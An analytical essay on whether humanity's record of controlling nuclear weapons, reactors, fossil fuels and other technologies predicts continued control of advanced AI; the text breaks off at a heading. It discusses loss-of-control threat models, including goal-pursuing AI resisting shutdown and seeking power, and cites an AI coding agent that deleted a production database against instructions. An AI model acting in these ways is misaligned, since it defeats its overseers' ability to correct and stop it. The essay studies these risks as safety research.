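# Human control over past technologies as evidence about advanced AI

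## The argument from past technologies and the terms it needs

For generations people have lived with technologies that can kill on a large scale, including nuclear weapons and reactors, chemical plants, airliners and computer networks. These have all done harm, some of it terrible, but people have mostly kept control over what they do, and have repaired, restricted or retired them when they went wrong. People cite this history as evidence in the debate over whether humans will keep control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems much more capable than today's that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some expect by default that the pattern will continue, while others think the history hardly bears on the question.

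Put as plainly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. Powerful technologies of the past have mostly stayed under human direction.
2. Advanced AI is a powerful technology.
3. So, in the absence of special evidence to the contrary, people should expect advanced AI to stay under human direction.

Logicians call this form a statistical syllogism: most things of one kind have some property, this thing is of that kind, so it probably has the property too. The form is reasonable, and motor insurers use it every day. But the strength of the argument depends on the count behind the word "most" and on the choice of "powerful technology" as the kind to which AI belongs, and people dispute both. Even someone who accepts the whole argument has only a starting point, because the conclusion leaves room for exceptions.

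### Priors, base rates and reference classes

A *default prior* is the probability someone starts from before weighing the evidence specific to a case. It matters because evidence multiplies the prior odds. Suppose two people see a piece of evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up if AI is going to escape human control as if it is not. If one began at 1% and the other at 50%, the first should move to about 9% and the second to about 91%. Much of the dispute is about the starting point because people who agree about the evidence can still end up far apart.

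A common way to get a prior is to count how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The set of past cases is the *reference class*, and the frequency of the outcome within it is the *base rate*. A traveller who wants to know the chance that tomorrow's flight will crash could use the record of all commercial flights, or only this airline's, or only this model of aircraft, or only flights since a certain year, and each gives a different number. A wide class has plenty of data, but much of it comes from flights unlike hers. The narrowest class, this airline flying this model in the last ten years, resembles her flight most closely but may contain too few flights to estimate the risk well. Suppose it holds 40,000 flights and no crashes. Even if the true rate were one crash in 40,000 flights, which would be alarming, a record of that length would have no crashes more than a third of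 the time.

In 1876 the logician John Venn asked for the probability that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, would live to sixty-one. He observed that Smith belongs to any number of classes at once, and different classes can give different probabilities. Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class. One proposed remedy is to use the class of cases that share all the features that affect the outcome. A house valuation, for example, should take account of the number of bathrooms, because prices vary with it, but not the colour of the owner's eyes. This remedy is hard to apply to AI because it requires knowing which features of a technology go with people losing control of it. When nobody knows, each side tends to propose the class that suits it, a habit that forecasters call reference class tennis.

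Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases, while taking the *inside view* means reasoning from the details of the case itself. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who plan from the inside view underestimate costs, delays and risks, and they recommended the outside view as a correction. In 2004, the forecast cost of a tram line in Edinburgh was £320 million, including a contingency. Reviewers compared the project with the overruns of earlier ones and concluded that it had an 80% chance of costing no more than £400 million. The line opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices, so the outside view had improved the estimate but left it well short. The reviewers had warned that this might happen, because their guidelines were meant for projects at the point of a decision to build. The tram had not reached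 that stage, so it did not quite belong in an otherwise good comparison class.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

The fullest recent statement of the optimistic position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to be about as transformative. They regard AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", rather than as something like a new species, and they think that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They mean this as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice.

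Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about control starts from a causal chain. Growing capability may give AI systems power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and power may lead to a loss of control. Writers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to make a system's aims match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power that capable systems get. They think this is manageable partly because they predict that AI will not be much more capable than people who are themselves using AI. Someone who doubts that prediction has less reason to accept the rest of their argument.

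As they describe it, control takes many forms, but public discussion focuses on two extremes. In one, developers align a model and then trust it to make safe decisions. In the other, a person approves every action, and either the approval becomes a formality or the product loses out to a cheaper, less safe one. Many ordinary engineering methods fall between these extremes. Auditors can examine a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitors can alert a person only when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts operations once some measure crosses a threshold. The rule of least privilege, taken from computer security, gives a program only the access its task requires. Designers can also make consequential actions reversible, or use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

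Their example of work too fast for people is running a nuclear reactor, where engineers build narrow automated tools for the parts that need superhuman speed and people keep control of the overall system. It is a good example because it shows that people can hand over the fast decisions without handing over everything. But the arrangement depends on the automation having a tightly limited job that its designers fixed in advance. The example leaves open the harder question of how far the arrangement extends to an AI system that people want precisely because it can do many jobs.

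The essay's historical evidence is mostly about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which firms competed by neglecting safety, among them steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, and argue that these races ended once regulation made the firms bear the costs. They see something similar in self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety records have done worse in the market. Their counterexample is social media, where companies arguably underemphasised safety, the harm was difficult to trace to a product, and regulators were slow. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone using the essay as a general forecast, since they note that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power.

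*AI as Normal Technology* makes only part of the numbered argument. It assumes that AI is similar enough to past technologies for well-established patterns to hold "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", which is nearly the third line. But the pattern it names there is diffusion, the pace at which a technology spreads through an economy, and a technology can spread slowly and still be hard to control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens criticizes this reasoning for jumping from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal.

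In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call their framework a "historically grounded default" and explain that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one without the other. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so does not look especially hard. That claim should be judged on evidence about engineering and institutions. In their original essay, they also deny that AI risk has any useful reference class, and they distrust every probability that people attach to it. The best-known defenders of the normal-technology view therefore decline to turn the historical record into a probability.

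In 2026 Narayanan kept the framework but stated more clearly when it might fail. In an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he again used historical analogy to argue that the transformation will take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. In the 2025 guide, the two men had conceded only in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement came about. In the main text, they argued that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside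 the systems.

By November it had become a research programme. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new non-profit laboratory, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first among their research questions. They report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first test of open-ended research. They still expect institutions to provide stability, though they think those institutions need serious reform, and they treat alignment as one defence among several. None of this withdraws the 2025 position, but it does show what kind of special evidence its authors would accept.

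### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts the argument has accepted that people will probably keep control of advanced AI. Two other conclusions often come in with it.

Human control over past technologies doesn't imply that AI will be benign, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. If AI is a normal technology, they expect it to bring the troubles that earlier ones brought, such as lost occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. These arise because people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. The factory owners of the Industrial Revolution had their machines well under control, and that didn't prevent such harms. The record of past technologies may therefore be reassuring about control while still giving reason to worry about most of AI's other effects.

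The other claim is that whoever fears a loss of control bears the burden of proof. A prior gives a starting estimate, but it doesn't settle who has to produce evidence or how much is enough to act on, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. Although a miss was far more likely, they kept measuring until they could settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid to explain what they call a speculative risk, one whose true size may be zero and which research can clarify, and they put catastrophic misalignment in that category. Their argument against heavy restrictions on AI adds the premises that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the strength of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that confining powerful AI to a few companies creates dangers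 of its own. Those are serious reasons, but they come from political theory and a view about concentrated power, not from the safety record of aircraft or reactors.

Placing the burden of proof on those who dismiss AI risk also needs support. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, hold that predictions from the past stand "on shaky ground" when people use them to dismiss AI risk. To the remark that nobody wrote rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly, they reply that AI already acts in the world, so safety work and invention have to proceed together. That is a fair answer, but they also advise starting to prepare at once because safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, and this wider advice still needs some account of what the preparation would cost. Their survey is also less neutral than its title suggests, as it sorts the sceptics'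 arguments by the type of mistaken thinking involved.

The main objection to the argument is that reactors, chemical plants and aircraft had no goals, so they never worked against people trying to switch them off. A system that pursues goals might, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain when setting out the standard worry in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The record of goalless technologies may therefore be weak evidence about such a system. Testing the objection requires first assessing how well people controlled ordinary technologies, then examining cases that come closer to having goals: domesticated animals, pathogens, invasive species, self-spreading malware and the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

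## Defining human control and its loss

Judging how well people have controlled past technologies requires deciding what counts as losing control, and the phrase already has many meanings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveys how several industries use it, in search of a definition that might suit AI. In car safety it covers a skid, in aviation an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity unauthorised access to personal data. Nuclear regulators apply it both to a runaway chain reaction and to a mislaid radioactive source. If all of these count, people lose control of technology every day, but if only disasters that nobody could stop count, they hardly ever do. The claim that past technologies have mostly stayed under human control therefore means little without a definition of which events count as losing it.

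### Four entries for each event

A workable record of each event includes whether the operator lost control, whether institutions lost control, whether anyone regained control and how long that took, and how much harm the event did.

Operator control means that a device does what the person running it commands. A driver who skids on ice loses operator control for a second or two, but the police can still close the road and the manufacturer can still recall the car, so institutions remain in control. Most technology failures are like this, and a record that didn't separate them from failures in which institutions also lose control would be of little use for thinking about AI.

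Institutional control means that owners, firms or states can stop, repair, restrict or withdraw a technology. It needs its own entry because it can be lost while operators still have control. If thieves steal a warhead and know how to fire it, they have operator control, and the state that built it has lost institutional control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so an entry should specify whose control it describes. The more serious fears about advanced AI are about losing institutional control, since a chatbot that ignores an instruction is a nuisance as long as its developer can still fix it or take it offline.

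The entry on recovery gives the time from when control lapses until people can halt the process again, even if they can't undo the damage. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a line of dominoes halfway without standing the fallen ones back up. The length of a lapse matters because a few seconds are enough to kill people in a car, whereas a slower process may leave weeks to react. The entry also roughly separates recoverable losses from permanent ones. Short of extinction, nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, so the entry for a loss that is still going on is "not yet".

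Harm needs a separate entry so that it isn't used as a measure of everything else. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI and found twelve concrete enough to plot by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to interrupt). Lacking better data, they used the same estimate of economic cost for both, so every scenario has to fall on the diagonal. That may be good enough for imagined catastrophes, but applied to history it would hide the events that are the strongest evidence against equating control with safety.

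### Why control and good outcomes come apart

On 6 August 1945 an American bomber crew, acting on orders, dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. It worked as designed and exploded close to the aiming point. Estimates of the dead by the end of that year range from about 70,000 to 140,000. The crew controlled the aircraft and the weapon, and their government controlled the crew, so the bombing is recorded as causing enormous harm without a loss of control. The people of the city had no control over any of it, so it matters whose control a record describes.

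The opposite happened over Montana in February 1970. An American fighter pilot, Gary Foust, couldn't get his F-106 out of a flat spin and ejected. The aircraft then came out of the spin without him and slid to a stop on its belly in a snow-covered field. Nobody was hurt, and the Air Force repaired the aircraft and put it back into service.

| Event | Did the operator lose control? | Did institutions lose control? | Did anyone regain it? | Harm |
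|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car skids on ice | Yes | No | Usually, within seconds | Anything from none to several deaths |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | No | No | Nothing to regain | About 70,000 to 140,000 deaths by the end of the year |
| F-106 over Montana, 1970 | Yes | No | The pilot never did; the aircraft landed itself | No injuries, a damaged aircraft |

Hiroshima is evidence about what people do with a weapon they control, so it doesn't prove that people can't control their inventions. The spin before the Montana landing was a loss of control, even though it ended in an empty field. A history compiled from casualty lists would leave it out.

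Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between control and alignment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. Neither control nor alignment with the developer ensures that the developer's objectives are good.

### Controllable devices and uncontrolled systems

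Each of the three events in the table involves a single machine. The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that people who looked at machines one at a time missed most of the problem. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he observed that the meaning of the word "technology" had changed.

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries people mostly spoke of machines, tools and factories. By the 1970s the word "technology" covered all of these, along with methods, organisations and whole systems. The claim that people have kept technology under control is much easier to defend for machines than for systems.

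Winner calls what happens to the systems technological drift. An essay on the blog Cyborgology summarises his view that societies commit themselves to networks of technology gradually, without noticing how hard it will be to back out, and that the side effects spread in ways that are often nearly impossible to control. Almost every driver can steer, brake and park, for example, but cars need roads, filling stations and refineries. Once shops and houses have spread out to suit drivers, a town can't easily do without cars, although no one ever decided that it should depend on them. Winner also described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to match the technical means they have, as Mars Hill Audio explains in introducing an extract from the book. A town that judges its streets by how fast the traffic moves has done this.

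Drift is difficult to score because control doesn't lapse on a particular date, and often nobody has tried to change course and failed. Unforeseen effects alone can't be the criterion, because every technology has them and would then count as out of control. Control of a whole also doesn't require control of every part. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who, with a dog, moves the flock where he wants it without controlling each sheep. A fair test is whether anyone can change the direction of the whole when they try.

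In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why such attempts so often go badly. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his best-known passage. Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". Collingridge's own example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when no one could have foreseen the air pollution. According to a law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people know so little early on because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it, sold it and made it part of their lives.

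The dilemma is less absolute than its name suggests. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a true dilemma and that the difficulty comes from missing information. Collingridge himself proposed ways round it, such as keeping alternatives available and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Control has also succeeded in at least one major case. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed a treaty to restrict them. Chin and colleagues cite the ban as a case in which humanity noticed a problem, decided what to do and did it, and the ozone layer is gradually recovering. Governments did gain control, but late, and it took decades to have its full effect. In the four-part record, Collingridge's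 dilemma therefore bears mainly on the time it takes to regain control.

### What AI policy means by losing control

Definitions of losing control of AI differ most over whether the loss has to be hard to reverse. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 people, defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require that the loss be hard to reverse.

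Stix and colleagues illustrate how much this matters with an AI coding system that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. They think the European definition could cover the incident. A definition limited to cases with no clear way to regain control would exclude it, because doing so was simple.

The same condition excludes nearly every accident with a past technology, because people did regain control. Someone who defines the loss of AI control this strictly, and then observes that people have hardly ever lost control of a technology, is partly restating the definition. It is equally misleading to count every disobeyed command in the past and treat the total as the rate of irreversible disasters. Recording institutions and recovery separately allows readers to apply either definition, as long as they use the same one for past technologies and AI.

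The Singapore definition is broad in another way. Song and colleagues include both systems that actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals and people passively ceding control. Uuk and colleagues, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, describe the passive kind as a process in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. This process doesn't require any AI system to disobey people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes societies that have become so dependent on AI that they cannot collectively decide to shut it off. This is close to Winner's drift, except that the systems people depend on would be making decisions.

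Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control from their assessment and focus on AI that seeks power, since a system that resists correction is harder to recover from. That limit is sensible for a study of AI behaviour, but it would be too narrow for scoring historical cases because it would exclude slow, collective failures in which every machine obeys its operator.

### Fossil-fuel emissions under two definitions

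Fossil fuels are the hardest case of this sort. If control means being able to direct, modify or shut something down, as in the European wording, then people have plainly kept control of them. Staff can turn off a power station, and governments can close one for good, as Britain showed when its last coal-fired station shut in 2024.

Chin and colleagues define control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Governments set a goal in 1992, when they agreed a convention to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, and they followed it with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

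| Entry | If control means being able to direct, modify or shut down | If control means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Kept | Kept |
| Institutional control | Kept: governments can close plants and restrict fuels | Lost: governments set goals and global emissions rose |
| Regained? | Nothing to regain | Not yet, more than thirty years after the 1992 convention |
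| Harm | Large and growing | Large and growing |

The facts and the harm are the same in both columns. The verdict changes because the definitions differ on whether an ability that people don't use is still control. A defender of the first verdict can say that governments could have cut emissions but chose cheap energy, perhaps wrongly. However, each government can cut only its own emissions, and gains little by doing so alone. No one in particular has the ability to cut the world's total, so it is odd to say that anyone has kept it.

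The second definition is also difficult to apply, because whether people were in control depends on which goal one picks. If they really wanted cheap energy, they largely got it, and so were in control. Reverse adaptation makes the problem worse, since people who adjust their goals to whatever a system delivers will always appear to control it. The Singapore wording doesn't settle the matter either, because other sources of energy offer a known path to lower emissions, but whether that path is clear depends on how much weight one gives to politics.

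The two definitions give the same result for most events. The first is easier to apply, because one can look for an order that somebody with authority gave and see whether it worked, so it is the better default for scoring accidents, with fossil fuels marked as disputed. But the choice of definition also affects the forecast. Anyone who doesn't count fossil fuels as a failure of control because governments could have acted must also say that a society able to switch off its AI systems, but never able to agree to do it, is still in control of them.

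## Scoring nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors rely on the same physics, but controlling them means different things. A reactor runs for months at a time, and its operators have to keep it cool even after they shut it down. Controlling a weapon means keeping it idle until a head of government orders its use. In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) relays the journalist Eric Schlosser's point that a nuclear state wants a weapon that always goes off when ordered and never goes off otherwise. These aims conflict because any lock that prevents an accident might also jam in a war, and for decades the people in charge of the weapons argued about which aim mattered more.

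### Thirty-two accidents

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* summarises 32 accidents. Its definition of an accident covers events such as an unauthorised launch, a fire or conventional explosion in a weapon, radioactive contamination, or the theft or loss of a weapon. None of the 32 produced even a partial nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union published no such list, but there is no known accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion in any country.

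The figure of 32 is less reliable than it looks. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the official total was 17 in 1968 and 27 in 1977, and that the official total still omits four accidents with Thor missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The Pentagon's researchers also removed some earlier entries, including a warhead that fell about eight feet from its missile and was dented. A study in the 1970s found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968, according to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*. Operators clearly lost control often, but the rate depends on which incidents are counted.

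Many of the 32 accidents could not have ended in a nuclear explosion, because in the early years crews usually kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb. When a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina, in March 1958, the conventional explosive went off and injured several people, but there was no capsule in the bomb or on the aircraft. Keeping the capsule separate was a very good safeguard because it made a nuclear explosion impossible, not just unlikely.

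The armed forces gave it up in the late 1950s for weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside, which were ready for immediate use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes documents from this period. In 1958 a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the probability of an accidental detonation "approaches zero". In February 1959 a study at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers many of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, described safety as a matter of probabilities, because a perfectly safe weapon would be useless.

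A few of these lapses have never ended. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* puts the number of weapons lost and never recovered at six. In February 1958 the crew of a B-47 damaged in a collision dropped a bomb into the sea off Tybee, Georgia, to avoid the risk of an explosion on landing. Divers searched for about two months before the Air Force gave it up as irretrievably lost. The US government can't repair, move or dismantle the bomb, so by the definition of institutional control it has lost control of it. The bomb had no nuclear capsule and, as far as anyone knows, has hurt nobody. By contrast, when a hydrogen bomb fell into the sea after a 1966 collision over Palomares, Spain, the Americans recovered it from the seabed within several months.

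### The bomb that fell near Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Airborne alert meant keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Three of the eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons, more than 200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

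One of them then went through most of the steps of a real attack, according to a 1987 Sandia review that Wellerstein quotes. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out an arming pin that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit. The falling bomb tore free of a cable, and its generator began to supply power. Pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in the nose sent the signal to fire. The bomb didn't explode because one more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

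The bomb had four safety mechanisms. According to a memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, reported in the Lincoln Daily News (2013), one of them didn't work in the air and the break-up of the aircraft had disabled two more. That left the cockpit switch, which was not very reliable. Engineers in an internal Sandia film mention some thirty cases in which switches of this type had operated unintentionally. The impact of the other Goldsboro bomb turned the same kind of switch to "armed", though the shock also broke the switch's contacts. That bomb was not close to exploding, because its parachute had failed and its high-voltage battery had never come on.

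People who agree on these facts still disagree about how close the accident came to a nuclear explosion. In the film, the Sandia engineers say both that the bomb worked exactly as designed and that every switch but one operated. Reese, in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, takes the first view and credits the safety devices with preventing the weapons from arming. Robert McNamara, who was Secretary of Defense, took the second, and told a meeting in 1963 that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". The Pentagon's public summary doesn't mention the switch. McNamara's description seems closer to the truth. Designers had put the last switch there for this purpose, but several barriers give strong protection only if they fail independently, and a single crash had removed most of them at once.

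The engineers learned from such accidents. In the late 1960s they adopted a standard that the chance of an accidental detonation anywhere in an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons should be at most one in a million per year. Newer weapons have what Reese calls strong links and weak links. A strong link is an open switch that closes only on a special signal, which a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. A weak link is a part that the detonator needs and that fails early in conditions such as a fire. The designers put the two side by side so that the weak link fails, disabling the detonator system, before the strong link can give way.

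Putting this into practice took much longer. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts reviewed the stockpile and found that, for certain kinds of accident, they couldn't calculate how unsafe any of the weapons would be. Senior officials reasoned that, because there had never been an accidental detonation, they could order more studies and wait for better weapons instead of replacing the whole stockpile. This disturbed the experts, who understood the weapons best and did not think the clean record was strong enough evidence of safety.

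### Coded locks and two-person rules

Strong links and safety switches guard against accidents, but not against a thief or a deranged officer, who could operate the switches correctly. Around 1960 an inspection team toured American weapons based with allies in Europe and found a fighter on alert with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a live nuclear weapon on board. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he started to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist with the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

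The pilot had operator control, while American institutional control depended on whether the sentry could shoot accurately. A permissive action link, or PAL, separates the two by putting a coded switch in the weapon's arming circuit, so that whoever holds the weapon can't use it without the code. With an early version, two custodians plugged a decoder into the weapon, and each entered two digits of a four-digit number. Gears inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock it. A skilled thief might have been able to bypass the first locks by rewiring the weapon, so designers later buried the locks deep inside and made the weapon disable itself after too many wrong codes.

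Every branch of the armed forces opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. President Kennedy was worried enough to stop sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. Officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered all weapons stationed with NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The services dropped their opposition when they saw that locks would let them scatter weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. When Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Fitting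 them took two more years and was finished about fourteen years after the order.

In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on fitting locks to the long-range Minuteman missile until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles eventually got a launch code, but Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintains that it was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) had objected that an earlier version of Blair's claim confused PALs, which lock the weapon itself, with the separate systems that control its use. If Blair is right, the code didn't keep out the launch crews, who were the people most able to misuse the missiles.

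Two-person rules are older and simpler. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and the critical switches need two people to operate them. The bomber force had such a policy by early 1959. Missile crews work in the same way today. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a code first enables the missile, and the two crew members must then give a "launch vote". The rule protects well against one malicious or unstable person. It is much weaker when both people wrongly believe, for example, that a war has begun.

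### The submarine B-59 and the false alarm of 1983

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. The Americans hunting them did not know about the torpedoes. In the best-known account, the captain of the submarine B-59, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire its nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented a nuclear war by refusing his consent.

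The National Security Archive (2022) pieced together a more complicated story from the recollections of the men involved. On the night of 27 October, B-59 surfaced because its batteries were flat. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and guns firing, and destroyers closed in. Savitsky thought the war had started and ordered an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

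The evidence for this is thin. None of the men who reported the order witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public account, a talk in 1997, he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and described the captain's error only as something that could have happened. He was defending the navy's reputation, so his reticence doesn't show that the others exaggerated. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that people dispute how close the captain came to firing, partly because the warhead needed preparation first. According to the blogger Ross's summary, the historian Serhii Plokhy used accounts by two of B-59's officers to show that, contrary to what many people had believed, Arkhipov hadn't talked the captain into surfacing.

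What remains of the story is still alarming. According to The National Interest, two officers' approval would normally have been enough to fire the weapon, and Arkhipov had a say only because he was the brigade's chief of staff and happened to be travelling on that submarine. For a few minutes, Soviet control of the weapon depended on him and, if the stairway account is right, on a man with a signalling lamp.

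On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre outside Moscow, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had found nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

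In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed the popular belief that Petrov had prevented a war. It insisted that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered firing on the evidence of a single system, and that satellites, radar and intelligence all had to agree. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but its main point is plausible, since radar would have continued to show no missiles. Petrov's judgement was probably one of several safeguards. It still mattered, because Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack and would have had only minutes to decide.

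### Three reactor accidents

Reactor accidents usually happen because cooling fails. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat for days and melts if it has no water to cool it.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a pump failure shut the reactor down, and a valve that had opened to relieve the pressure stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only whether the command to close had been sent. Other instruments made it look as though there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps that were protecting the core, and about half of the core melted. They closed a backup valve after more than two hours and had steady cooling by that evening. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity, and investigators found no deaths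 that they could attribute to the accident. The pumps had responded to every command, but the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Institutions had also failed to pass on a warning to them after the same type of valve stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977.

The Chernobyl accident, in Soviet Ukraine, was caused by the reactor's design as well as its operation. On 26 April 1986 the staff were running a test at very low power, with safety systems switched off and most of the control rods out of the core. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the rods briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. Within seconds a surge of power blew the reactor apart. An international advisory group at first put most of the blame on the operators, then in 1992 shifted much of it to the design. Soviet engineers had seen the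 effect of the rods in tests in 1983, but had not fixed it or made sure that operators knew about it.

Helicopter crews dropped thousands of tonnes of sand, lead and boron on the burning reactor at Chernobyl. The release of radioactivity fell sharply after about ten days, but later investigators found that most of the material had missed the core. The release probably fell in large part because the molten fuel spread into the rooms below and cooled there. The Soviet government evacuated the region, built a shelter over the ruin and modified its other reactors of the same type. There is good evidence that it controlled those other reactors, but it is unclear how far it controlled the burning one.

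The operators did little to cause the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. With hardly any power, the staff couldn't run the pumps or read the instruments, and at one point they connected car batteries to get readings. Three reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there, but the plant's defences were designed for less than 6 metres. The Onagawa plant, closer to the epicentre but built on higher ground, survived. The government didn't declare the damaged reactors stable until December, and the melted fuel is still inside them. Yet institutions still had firm control of the technology as a whole, since Japan had shut down all its power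 reactors by May 2012.

### How often reactor cores have melted

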